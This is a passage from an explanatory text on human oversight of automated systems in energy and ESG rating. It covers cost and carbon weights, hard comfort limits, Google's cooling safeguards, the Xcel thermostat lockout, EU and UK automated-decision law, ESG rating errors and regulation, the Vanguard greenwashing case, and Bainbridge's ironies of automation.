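The program compares the plans available for the next day and picks the one with the lowest total. The carbon price turns tonnes of carbon dioxide into pounds so that the program can add them to the energy bill. An owner who cares about emissions can set this price as high as she likes, even if no one pays it as a tax. The program might count discomfort in degree-hours, so that a room two degrees too cold for three hours scores six. The discomfort weight is then the amount the owner would spend to avoid one degree-hour. The program discards any plan that breaks a hard limit, however low its total.

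In an invented example that leaves out discomfort for now, a program chooses between two plans for a winter's day. Plan A costs £100 and emits 400 kg of carbon dioxide, while Plan B costs £112 and emits 300 kg. Plan B costs £12 more and saves 0.1 tonnes, so the program picks it only if the carbon price is above £120 a tonne. At £50 a tonne, the totals including carbon are £120 for A and £127 for B, so the program picks A. At £150, they are £160 and £157, so it picks B.

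Even with perfect estimates of cost and emissions, the program would choose differently for two owners with different carbon prices. The weight on discomfort also affects the choice. If plan B adds 20 degree-hours of discomfort and the owner values each at 20p, B's total rises by £4, and the program chooses B only if the carbon price is above £160 a tonne. An owner who had set the carbon price at £150 to get plan B would now get plan A.

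Choosing the weights is a low-stakes decision in one office but a high-stakes one in software that controls the heating in 100,000 homes. The person entering them on a settings page may not realise this. If nobody changes the defaults, the decision has been made by whichever of the supplier's programmers entered them.

### A limit for one resident

Suppose the building is a block of flats, and one resident has a heart condition that makes cold dangerous. Plan B saves carbon by letting the flats cool to 16°C before dawn. The owner adds a hard limit that this resident's flat must never fall below 18°C. (The figure is invented, and a real one should come from someone with medical knowledge.) Plan C follows plan B but keeps the resident's floor warm. The table again omits the discomfort weight.

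| Plan | Cost | Emissions | Coldest point in the flat | Total at £50 a tonne | Total at £150 | Total at £250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £100 | 400 kg | 19°C | £120 | £160 | £200 |
| B | £112 | 300 kg | 16°C | £127 | £157 | £187 |
| C | £118 | 320 kg | 18°C | £134 | £166 | £198 |

Without the limit, the program picks A at £50 and B at the two higher prices. It never picks C, because B is both cheaper and cleaner. The limit removes B, and the program then picks C over A only above £225 a tonne.

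At £150, protecting the resident makes the program switch from B to A, so the whole block emits 100 kg more and the owner saves £12. She may have expected the program to keep the low-carbon plan and warm one floor, but at her carbon price the carbon saving isn't worth the extra cost. To protect the resident and keep emissions low, she has to raise the carbon price or give the program another option, such as a small heater in the one flat.

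She could instead have added a penalty of, say, £5 to the total of any plan that lets the flat get too cold. Plan B would then beat plan A at carbon prices above £170 a tonne. If a new manager later raised the carbon price to £200 for good environmental reasons, the resident's flat would drop to 16°C even though nobody had changed the comfort settings. Penalties suit things that people are willing to trade, unlike a resident's safety.

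Penalties based on averages are worse. In a block of 200 flats, one flat that is four degrees too cold raises the average shortfall by only 0.02 degrees, which hardly affects the total. Older homes could receive less energy in this way, as RAND fears, without anyone intending it.

Hard limits have their own difficulties. The program can enforce the 18°C limit only where it has a thermometer, and a thermometer in a warm hallway is a poor guide to the temperature in the bedroom. The owner has to know about a tenant's heart condition and find out when a frail tenant moves in or out. On some days no plan will satisfy every limit, because the boiler has failed or the grid operator has asked for a large cut in demand. Someone has to decide beforehand which limit to relax first, or whom the program should call.

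### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's data centres were an early large-scale case of software working within such limits. Servers give off a great deal of heat, and removing it uses a lot of electricity. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended how to run the cooling. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that managers decided whether to follow each recommendation, and that the cooling systems used around 40% less energy.

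In August 2018 Google announced that its software now directly controlled the cooling in several data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that the change was prompted by the operators, who had until then carried out the software's recommendations themselves. The operators had learned from these recommendations, for instance that it was better to spread the work over more machines, but implementing them took too much effort and supervision.

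Every five minutes the system collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature, and the system selects the actions that use the least energy while satisfying its safety constraints. It sends these to the data centre, where a local control system checks them again before carrying them out. The objective measures only energy use, so it treats electricity from wind and gas the same. If the company wanted the system to favour clean electricity, it would have to add carbon to the objective.

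Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The system estimates its confidence in each possible action and drops those it is unsure of. It checks the rest against a list of constraints the operators wrote, and the local system then checks them against its own list. While the AI is in control, the cloud software and the site communicate constantly. If monitoring detects a breach of the constraints, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer so that the equipment doesn't jolt. Rule-based control is available as a fallback, and an operator can override the AI at any time.

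The second check is probably the most valuable of these for oversight. When the AI is wrong about an unusual situation, its confidence estimate may also be wrong, but a separate local system with its own constraints can still reject the instruction.

Direct control improved on the historical baseline by 12% at first and by about 30% after nine months. The company had deliberately kept the AI within a narrow range of operating conditions, and Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some savings for safety. The gap between 40% and 30% may not measure those lost savings, because the two figures may not cover the same sites or use the same baseline. Both figures come from the company, and Gamble and Gao don't report how often operators overrode the AI or why, which would be more useful for judging the oversight.

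One operator was amazed to see the AI use winter weather to produce colder water than usual, which saved energy. But operators can't always tell whether an unfamiliar action is clever or faulty. The limits matter most in these moments because they restrict the harm a faulty action could do.

More recent work extends automatic control from cooling to computing. Adshead, writing in Computer Weekly, describes a British trial in which software from the company Emerald AI cut a data centre's demand by up to 40% while critical work ran as normal. It responded to surges in demand at half-time in football matches and held demand down for as long as ten hours. In a simulated grid emergency, it shed 30% of the load in 30 seconds. A manager would not have time to consider which jobs to pause, so someone has to label the critical ones beforehand. If a hospital's records system had the wrong label, it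 would be paused with the rest. The partners in the trial estimate that such software could make more than 2 gigawatts available to the grid when needed, but a successful trial at one site is not enough to show this.

### What automatic load reduction might save

The RAND figures mentioned earlier, for a cold European week, give an idea of what is at stake beyond a single company. They come from *The use of AI for improving energy security*, in which van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues (2024) scanned the literature for uses of AI in electricity and tested several of them in PyPSA, a computer model of a power system.

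Load reduction, which automatically holds a building's temperature with less energy, produced the 10% saving and more than doubled reserves. Load shifting, which moves consumption to cheaper hours (for instance, by delaying a washing machine until the evening), hardly affected prices but improved reserves and smoothed out sharp swings in demand. Automatic control of wind farm turbines saved almost nothing.

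The gains came from the customers' side of the meter, where the software affects people's rooms and appliances. Van Soest and colleagues warn that their method may have missed benefits on the grid's side, and they found that combining several applications didn't necessarily improve every aspect of energy security. Their figures come from a modelled week and have not yet been observed on a real grid.

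Software can only make savings of this sort within the temperature limits that people set. If every building must stay within half a degree of its target, the software has little room to adjust energy use. Occupants can also make reserves unreliable. A grid operator may count on 1,000 buildings to use less electricity on a freezing evening, which is when occupants are most likely to turn the heating back up.

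### Colorado, August 2022

Xcel Energy, a utility in Colorado, dealt with that problem by taking the override away. Customers in its demand response programme, AC Rewards, received $100 for joining and $25 a year to let the company adjust their smart thermostats on hot summer days. According to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, they could normally override the adjustments. On a Tuesday in August 2022, with temperatures in the 90s Fahrenheit (above 32°C), 22,000 of them could not do so for several hours.

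Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home and found the thermostat fixed at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C), with a message about an energy emergency. On social media, some customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C). If those reports were right, limiting the thermostat setting didn't keep every home near the set temperature, and protecting people from heat requires a limit on the room temperature itself.

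Xcel had never done this before in the programme's six years. Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, attributed the lockout to an unexpected outage in the city of Pueblo during hot weather and heavy use of air conditioners. He defended it by saying that customers had chosen to join and had agreed to give up some control in return for the payments, and that a short period of discomfort helped everybody.

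Xcel has a good argument for blocking overrides. If each locked air conditioner saved one kilowatt (an invented figure), the total saving would have been 22 megawatts. If 40% of the customers had overridden the adjustment, only about 13 megawatts would have remained, at the one time in six years when the company most needed it. A power cut would also have been worse than a warm house, because it stops the air conditioning altogether.

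But the weather that made the reduction valuable to the grid also made a hot house more dangerous, so customers lost the override on the day when a frail person was most likely to need it. Talarico said he hadn't known the company could lock the thermostat. Whatever the programme's terms allowed, members had been able to override for six years and had little reason to expect a lock. People at Xcel were still in control that afternoon, but they couldn't know who was at home, and the customers who did know couldn't change the setting.

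The programme was also small. Boston 25 News reports that it had 22,000 members, out of 1.3 million electricity customers in the state, so the lockout affected under 2% of Xcel's customers and apparently every member. Xcel could have kept most of the benefit with a less drastic rule, such as releasing any home above a certain indoor temperature or with a registered medical need. If one household in twenty had qualified, the company would have lost roughly a twentieth of the reduction. It could also have let anyone else leave for the day by giving up that year's $25, which would have discouraged casual overrides but still given someone who felt ill a way out.

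### Credit, tariffs and disconnection

Unlike a lockout, which treats every member alike, some automated decisions single out individuals. A supplier's program might refuse a customer credit, offer her a more expensive tariff because it predicts she will pay late, or select her home for disconnection. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

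The regulation gives automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Disconnection would almost certainly count too, and a higher tariff might, depending on the size of the increase. Lowering someone's heating by one degree on a mild afternoon probably wouldn't.

Under the article's three exceptions, a company may use a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. A stricter rule applies to sensitive information such as health data. A program that decided by itself whether a resident's heart condition qualified her for protection from disconnection might therefore need her explicit consent,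 or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

A supplier that buys a credit score could argue that the score is only information and that its own staff make the decision. The judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case mentioned earlier, addresses this argument. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the decisions.

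The CJEU disagreed, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Any other reading would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain a decision it hadn't made, and the bank couldn't explain a score whose workings it didn't know. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if no customer complains.

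The conclusion rests on a finding of fact about how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so whether a score counts as a decision or only as evidence could depend on how a company uses it. Suppose one energy supplier demands a deposit from everybody who scores below 500, while staff at another also look at the customer's payment record and often waive the deposit. The judgment clearly applies to the first supplier's use of the score, but probably not to the second's. It does not help a company that loses investors because of a poor ESG rating, since Article 22 protects only human beings.

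In a 2025 case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company actually used their data to reach the result. If the company claims trade secrecy, a court or data-protection authority must weigh that claim against the person's right to an explanation.

Article 22 may change. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that a European Commission proposal would move it away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states' governments then seem to have resisted, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that appeared to keep the article's structure. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection,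 cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes GDPR amendments on matters such as pseudonymised data, scientific research and breach-reporting deadlines, but does not mention Article 22. Talks with the European Parliament can begin only once its members have agreed their own position, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports, so the existing article still applies.

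### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain has already moved to a looser rule. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in British law with four new articles, 22A to 22D. They took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, describes the change as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

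A British energy supplier may therefore usually let a program decide on a tariff or a disconnection without human involvement. The supplier must tell the customer about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Strict conditions still apply to health data and other sensitive information, as Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* explains.

Article 22 does not define "solely", but the British Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, which is about hiring, interprets the test as requiring a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change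 the outcome.

A supplier's program might list 300 homes for disconnection each morning and leave a clerk 100 minutes to approve the list, or 20 seconds per home. If she sees only a name and a risk score, she can remove a home but has no information that would give her a reason to. Her involvement is then hardly meaningful, and the supplier would owe every customer on the list the full set of safeguards. The supplier would have a much better case that a person had decided if she had 30 homes to review, could see each payment record and any medical notes, and could phone the household.

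The British test doesn't fully solve the problem in the SCHUFA case. That judgment came after Brexit, so British courts may consider it but needn't follow it. If the clerk always accepts an outside agency's score, the supplier has probably made a solely automated decision and has to let the customer contest it, but the supplier may not know why the score was low. A careful supplier would have its contract require the agency to provide reasons.

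It is not yet clear how strictly the ICO will apply the test. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Its new guidance covers bought-in tools as well as a company's own. The consultation on the guidance closed on 29 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling*). The law firm Edwin Coe expects the final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice (*AI and recruitment*).

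As with power cuts, an appeal after a winter disconnection may come too late. British electricity supply licences forbid a supplier to disconnect a pensioner in winter if it knows or has reason to believe that the person lives alone. A supplier that automates disconnections has to program this rule as a hard limit, because a large enough debt would outweigh a penalty.

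## Human review of ESG ratings, disclosures and investment screens

An ESG rating mixes facts with choices, unlike the rule about pensioners, which a supplier can program because a customer's age is a matter of fact. Documents can show whether a factory emitted 84,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide last year, but not whether those emissions should count for more than its accident record. Reviewers have to separate facts from choices because they can use evidence to correct a wrong fact, but a choice they disagree with may still be legitimate.

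### From annual report to exclusion

Suppose a packaging company has sales of €400 million a year. A rating firm's software scores it, and an investment fund uses the score to decide whether to hold its shares. (The company and its figures are invented.)

The software starts by gathering the company's reports and news about it. It may pick up last year's report by mistake, or one from a subsidiary with a similar name. A reviewer can catch both errors by checking the year and the legal entity on the first page. Missing documents are harder to notice. If a local newspaper reported a chemical leak in Polish and the software searches only in English, nothing on the reviewer's screen will look wrong. She has to find out which sources the software searched and which files it failed to open.

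Software that extracts figures from a company's report can get the units wrong. If the report lists emissions as 84 in a table headed "thousand tonnes" and the software misses the heading, it records 84 tonnes, a thousandth of the actual amount. It can also copy the previous year's column or mistake a target for a result. A reviewer can settle any of these in a minute or so if the software shows her the page the figure came from. An automatic check can flag figures for her to review, such as a 99.9% fall in emissions in one year, which is almost certainly a mistake.

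A reviewer can't check some figures against a source. The company hasn't published its suppliers' emissions, so the software multiplies the company's sales by an industry average of 600 tonnes per million euros and gets 240,000 tonnes. The true figure might be 150,000 if the company buys mostly recycled material. The reviewer can still check the arithmetic and whether the software put the company in the right industry. She can also make sure the figure stays labelled as an estimate, because a later reader will otherwise take it for a measurement.

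Scoring turns the figures into points, usually by comparing the company with others. The packaging company's own emissions are 210 tonnes per million euros of sales, which may be poor among all packaging makers but quite good among makers of glass bottles. The reviewer can calculate one score by hand to check whether the software followed the rating firm's method. The firm has to choose the comparison group, so she has no correct answer to check that choice against.

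Suppose the company scores 40 for environment, 60 for social matters and 50 for governance. Its rating is 50 with equal weights, but 46 with 60% on environment and 20% on each of the others. Both calculations are correct, but the fund excludes every company rated below 48, so the company stays in with equal weights and is excluded with the heavier environmental weight. Correcting a fact could also change the outcome. If the software had used an out-of-date emissions figure and the right one raised the environmental score to 48, the rating with the heavier environmental weight would be 50.8 and the company would stay in the fund.

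A fund manager can't assess the company from its overall score of 46 alone. She also needs the three separate scores, a note of which inputs are estimates, and the distance from the threshold. A bank might use the same score to refuse the company a loan, or a supermarket might use it to drop the company as a supplier. The supermarket's decision is probably the hardest to reverse, because a small supplier that loses its main customer may close before anyone corrects the score.

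A reviewer who finds a factual error should correct it and recalculate the score. If she thinks the weights are wrong, she should raise this with the people who set them, because changing one company's score by hand would hold that company to a different rule from its competitors.

### How small error rates add up

A program that reads each figure correctly 98% of the time sounds reliable. But if a report has 50 fields and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

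0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36,

so only about 36% of reports are wholly correct. The average report contains one error, and a rating firm that covers 1,000 companies has about 1,000 wrong figures in its database. To get 95% of reports wholly correct, the program would need about 99.9% accuracy per field.

Human review helps less than one might hope. If a reviewer checks every field, catches 60% of the errors and adds none, the share of fields with errors falls from 2% to 0.8%, but about 33% of reports still contain a mistake.

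Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A program that misreads one table heading may get ten figures wrong together. If all errors came in batches of ten, the same 98% accuracy would leave about 90% of reports entirely correct and the other 10% badly wrong. Such errors are easier for a person to catch, because ten absurd figures in one report stand out more than one slightly wrong figure in each of ten reports.

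Nor does every field matter equally. An error of one in the number of board members will rarely change an investment decision, while an error in total emissions may. A reviewer with limited time should start with the heavily weighted figures of companies close to a threshold. (She also needs some random checks, which belong with the testing of oversight.)

### Language models and sustainability reports

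The 98% is an assumption, and how close current software comes to it depends on the task. *ESGenius* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 50 language models on 1,136 multiple-choice questions about ESG and sustainability. Leading models answered only about 55–70% correctly without reference passages. One mid-sized model improved from about 64% to 80% when given relevant passages. The questions tested general knowledge, so the scores aren't estimates of how often a model would misread a company's emissions.

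*Climate Finance Bench* (Mankour, Chafai and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a rating firm's work, with 330 questions about 33 companies' sustainability reports. Some questions required only copying out a fact, while others required calculation or reasoning. The main obstacle was finding the passage containing the answer. A model that searches a 200-page report for the company's emissions may accurately quote a figure that covers only one factory. A reviewer who checks only that the number appears on the cited page would approve it, so she also has to check what the number refers to.

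The layout of ESG documents also causes trouble for models. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built *MMESGBench* from 45 ESG documents and 933 questions, including some that depend on charts or on several pages. Models given the pages as images, or able to search for relevant passages, did much better than models given only the text. The benchmark also includes questions that the document doesn't answer. These matter in practice because a missing figure should be left blank, and a plausible invented figure is much harder to notice than a blank.

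All three tests used models available by 2025, and newer ones probably do better. But a rating firm that buys a newer model still needs to measure its accuracy on the kinds of report the firm processes, including scanned pages and non-English text.

### Why raters disagree

Even if the software made no mistakes, another rating firm might give the packaging company a very different score. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six prominent raters' scores for the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two raters, which would be 1 if their scores rose and fell exactly together, ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. A company in one ESG rater's top tenth could be below average for another.

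To find out why, they sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and labour practices, and averaged each rater's indicators within each category. They then estimated the weight each rater gave each category. The resulting formulas accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in the original ratings, which was close enough to separate three sources of disagreement.

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
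|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One rater judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Scope | One rater considers lobbying, another leaves it out | 38% |
| Weights | Two raters consider both subjects but differ on which matters more | 6% |

Better fact-checking would probably leave most of the 56% in place, because staff turnover and court cases are different measures of labour practices, and both figures could be accurate. But some of the disagreement does look like error. Public records should show whether a company has separate people as chair and chief executive, yet the correlation on this was only 0.59. The correlation for membership of the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme for responsible business, was 0.92, though both should have been close to 1.

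Across hundreds of companies, differences in weights explain much less of the disagreement between ratings than differences in what raters measure and how. But weights can still decide the outcome for a company near a fund's threshold, as they did for the packaging company.

Raters agreed even less on specific subjects than on broad ones. The average correlation was 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy, compared with 0.53 for overall environmental scores, perhaps because errors in different categories partly cancel out in the overall score. A fund that excludes companies based only on their water score does not get this benefit, so it has more reason to check the evidence behind each exclusion.

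Berg and colleagues also found that a company with a high score in one category tended to get high scores from the same rater in others. This rater effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores after they allowed for the company and the category. They suggest the effect may reflect how raters organise their work. If so, a rating firm could have its analysts check each category before they see the overall score, so that a good general impression doesn't make them lenient.

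The sorting required judgement because most raters don't share their raw data, but using another set of categories or data from 2017 gave consistent results. All the data predates today's language models, and repeating the analysis with current ratings could produce different shares.

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022) found that companies that disclosed more about ESG tended to get more divergent ratings. This may be because longer reports give raters more to interpret differently. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose making all raters use the same standard, because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate and raters would have less reason to improve. Despite the disagreement among raters, they find useful information in the scores, especially about how ESG relates to share returns.

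A reviewer therefore can't treat another firm's rating as the right answer. If her software gives the packaging company 46 and a competitor gives it 62, she has good reason to look for a misread figure. If she finds none, the two firms may be measuring different things.

### The case for automation

Most of this disagreement arose when people did much more of the reading, so it is a poor argument for going back to manual review. In 2014, raters disagreed even about whether one person held two jobs. A program that looks this up every month and records the page may well be an improvement.

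Coverage is probably the strongest argument for automation. In Berg and colleagues' data, one rater covered 1,665 companies and another 9,662. If an analyst needed an assumed but plausible two days to read each company's reports, the larger set would take nearly 90 analysts a full year. A rater without software would have to cover fewer companies or read less about each. Smaller companies and those that publish in less common languages would probably lose coverage first, and a fund may refuse to hold a company that has no rating.

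Software is also more consistent. Two analysts may disagree about whether a vague promise to "reduce emissions significantly" counts as a target, and the same analyst may judge it differently at different times. A program with fixed settings can apply one definition to every report. If the definition is poor, the rating firm can correct it once and rescore every company.

A program can detect news of a chemical leak within minutes, whereas an annual review might not include it for eleven months. An analyst can still confirm that the leak happened at the rated company, and not at one with a similar name, before approving a downgrade.

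The best arrangement is probably for software to read everything and find inconsistencies, while people examine the doubtful cases and decide what to measure. Analysts would also have time to call a company about a missing figure, which is likely to improve a rating more than rechecking fifty figures that were already right.

### The EU's rules for ESG raters

The AI Act doesn't list companies' ESG ratings as high-risk, but *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) covers the firms that issue them, whether or not they use AI. It has applied since 2 July 2026. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) authorises and supervises these firms.

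The regulation treats facts and methods separately. A rater must take steps to ensure that its information is of sufficient quality and comes from reliable sources. It must notify a company at least two full working days before first rating it, so that the company can point out factual errors. On request, it must also show the company the data free of charge. The packaging company could use this procedure to explain that "84" meant thousands of tonnes, but not to argue for a lower weight on emissions, because the regulation calls the procedure "a pure fact-checking tool" and gives companies no say over methods or results.

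Two days' notice gives a company little time to trace a figure through several departments, and the notice applies only to the first rating. If the software makes a mistake in next year's update, the company will have to notice it and complain. Complaints can concern the data, the way the rater applied its method, or whether the rating represents the company fairly. People who took no part in determining the rating must investigate them.

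Raters' methods must be rigorous, systematic, independent and justifiable, and raters must review them at least once a year. But neither ESMA nor any government may interfere with the content of the methods. Raters must give separate environmental, social and governance ratings, or publish the weights used to combine them. With those weights, the fund manager could see that 60% of the packaging company's rating came from its environmental score, and decide whether that suits the fund.

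A rater may change a rating only in accordance with its published method, which protects companies from favouritism. An analyst who finds a misread figure can correct it, but if she only feels that a score of 46 is unfair, she can't raise it to 50 unless the method allows that kind of judgement. A rater that wants its analysts to overrule the software in unusual cases should therefore write down in advance when they may do so and what evidence they need.

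ESG rating analysts must have suitable training, knowledge and experience. They can't take part in fee negotiations with the companies they rate or influence the rating of a company whose shares they hold directly. The regulation also bars raters from selling consulting services to companies or investors, since a rater that earned money by advising a company would have a reason to rate it favourably.

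Each rater must have internal controls that include management approval before a rating goes out. It must also have a permanent, independent oversight function with access to the firm's management body and all the information it needs, though small raters can ask ESMA to exempt them from this second requirement. The regulation doesn't specify how long an approval should take or how closely a manager must look, so a manager who approves 3,000 updated ratings with one click might meet the letter of the rule while providing only nominal oversight.

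Records may prove more useful than the approval itself. A rater must keep them for at least five years, in enough detail for someone to replicate and fully understand how it reached a rating. Where applicable, they must include the names of the analysts who took part and the people who approved the rating. They must also include the names of those who developed and approved the method, so someone is identifiable even where a formula largely determined the rating. A language model may give different answers to the same question, so a rater that uses one would be wise to save the model's outputs and record which version it used.

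A rater that uses AI to collect data or produce ratings must disclose this publicly, along with the technology's current limitations and risks. It must also explain the AI method to clients and rated companies. Neither provision mentions an error rate, so a rater could describe its language model in detail without revealing how often it misreads a table. Raters do have to tell clients what data quality controls they use, how often they apply them and what happens when they find a problem, so a fund manager could use that disclosure to ask about errors. A more detailed regulation from the European Union (2026), published on 28 July, specifies what raters must disclose. The law firm Linklaters notes that it applies retroactively from 2 July.

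Many ESG raters currently operate under temporary permission. Those already active in the EU have until 2 November 2026 to apply for authorisation or, if they are small, to register under a lighter temporary regime. Under ESMA's *Publication or distribution of ESG ratings by third parties* (2026), other companies may keep distributing these raters' ratings until ESMA has decided on each application.

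The regulation leaves out much of the process in the packaging company example. It doesn't cover firms that sell emissions data without a rating, even if one extracts the wrong figure and sells it to several raters. It also excludes ratings that a bank produces only for its own use, and it doesn't regulate how investors use ratings. The European Commission must report by January 2029 on, among other things, whether the law should include data suppliers.

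### Company reports and who signs for them

A rating also depends on the company's own report, and fewer European companies will have to publish one. In early 2026 the EU narrowed its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, generally for financial years from 2027. The packaging company, with sales of €400 million, falls outside the new scope. Its larger customers can still ask it for data, but the amended rules limit what they can demand from suppliers with 1,000 employees or fewer. Raters will probably have to fill more gaps with estimates, which reviewers can't check against a source document.

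Companies that still have to report must get "limited" assurance from an outside provider, which checks enough to report whether it found anything suggesting that the sustainability statement was materially wrong. Auditors of financial accounts give "reasonable" assurance, which takes more work and supports a positive opinion that the accounts are right. The EU had planned to require reasonable assurance for sustainability reports later, but dropped the plan in the same reform.

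The company's directors are collectively responsible for the report, and the auditor, or another approved assurance provider where national law allows one, signs the opinion on it. Neither is responsible for errors that others introduce later. If the report correctly gives emissions of 84 thousand tonnes and a rater's software records 84, the rater is responsible for the mistake. A fund manager who sees that an auditor has checked the emissions should therefore check whether her figure matches the report. The ESG ratings regulation helps a little, because raters must tell their clients whether their data sources have been assured.

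### Vanguard's ethical bond fund

Accurate data and careful scoring do not help with holdings that nobody screens. In September 2024, in a case that was not about AI, an Australian judge ordered Vanguard Investments Australia to pay A$12.9 million for misleading the public about its "Ethically Conscious" bond fund. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the regulator that brought the case, called this the highest penalty yet for greenwashing, which means making false or exaggerated environmental or ethical claims (ASIC, 2024).

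The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Vanguard Investments Australia Ltd (No 2)* (2024) concerned a Vanguard fund that followed an index Bloomberg had designed at Vanguard's request. The research firm MSCI screened bond issuers for Bloomberg. Vanguard told investors that researchers had screened securities against ESG criteria before the fund included them, and that the fund excluded those that failed.

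The company screen had three gaps. It generally covered only companies listed on a stock exchange. Where several related companies shared a stock exchange code, MSCI researched the one with the most debt and applied the result to the rest. From July 2020, the fossil fuel screen also missed companies that earned money from transporting thermal coal or exploring for it.

In February 2021, about 74% of the Vanguard fund by market value had not been screened. However, the fund also held government and other bonds, and Vanguard's website and formal product documents claimed only to screen securities issued by companies. Among corporate bonds, the unscreened share was 6.4%. A media release, an interview and a presentation gave the impression that the screen covered the whole fund, so 74% is the fairer measure for those statements. The fund held at least 23 securities from 12 issuers that broke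 its criteria, which included rules on fossil fuels and alcohol.

On 30 July 2018, shortly before the fund opened, a senior product manager at Vanguard emailed MSCI to ask whether the screen applied only to companies. MSCI replied the next day that it generally applied only to companies and to government-related issuers that operate like companies, and not to treasury, sovereign or securitised bonds. The media release went out a month later, and in December the same manager gave the interview and the presentation.

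Both sides agreed that Vanguard had not meant to break the law. The regulator argued that staff had been reckless and that compliance or oversight had failed, which Vanguard disputed. The regulator didn't claim that investors had lost money, only that they had lost the chance to invest according to their values. Vanguard pointed out that withdrawals hadn't risen noticeably after it corrected its statements. The judge was not convinced that this showed the errors were unimportant to investors, since people also consider tax and past performance before they sell.

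A reviewer who checked every company on the exclusion list might have found each decision correct and still missed the unscreened bonds, because they never appeared on the list. To find them, she would have had to check each of the fund's holdings for a research record. An ordinary database could run that check every night without AI, provided someone had first decided that a bond with no record should count as a failure.

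## How well people catch the errors of automated systems

A reviewer could not have caught Vanguard's unscreened bonds from a list that left them out. Most errors are easier to catch, because the wrong figure or district appears on the reviewer's screen with a button to reject it. Psychologists were studying how often people reject such errors long before AI was used in control rooms. Their results are discouraging on average, but people do much better on some tasks than on others.

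### Bainbridge's ironies

In the classic paper *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate, often because they consider operators unreliable. Operators are left with the rest, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Both tasks need skills that people acquire and keep by running the process themselves, which operators no longer do.

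An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so after some years of monitoring, the experienced operator may handle the process like a beginner. The knowledge needed to diagnose a fault also fades, because people recall best what they use often. The operator will probably have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

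Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never learn to do so. The same could happen in a grid control room. An engineer who spent ten years choosing which power stations to call on can tell when a program's choice is odd, but a successor who has only accepted or refused the program's choices has much less to compare them with.

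Attention is also limited. Bainbridge, citing vigilance studies that go back to 1950, wrote that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor for rare faults, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. In Ohio in 2003, nobody noticed a failed alarm for well over an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

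Bainbridge argued that an operator asked to monitor automated decisions has been given "an impossible task". A company usually automates a decision because the computer makes it better than the operator does, and then asks the operator to check the computer. If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and faster, the operator can't confirm in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company automated the decision because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator's judgement is a poor basis for rejecting the result.

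That seems too strong as a general claim, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding one. Finding the cheapest schedule for 300 power stations may require an optimiser, but an engineer can see within a minute that the schedule relies on a station that closed for repairs yesterday. The argument is strongest when people have the same information as the program and no quicker way to test its answer than working it out themselves.

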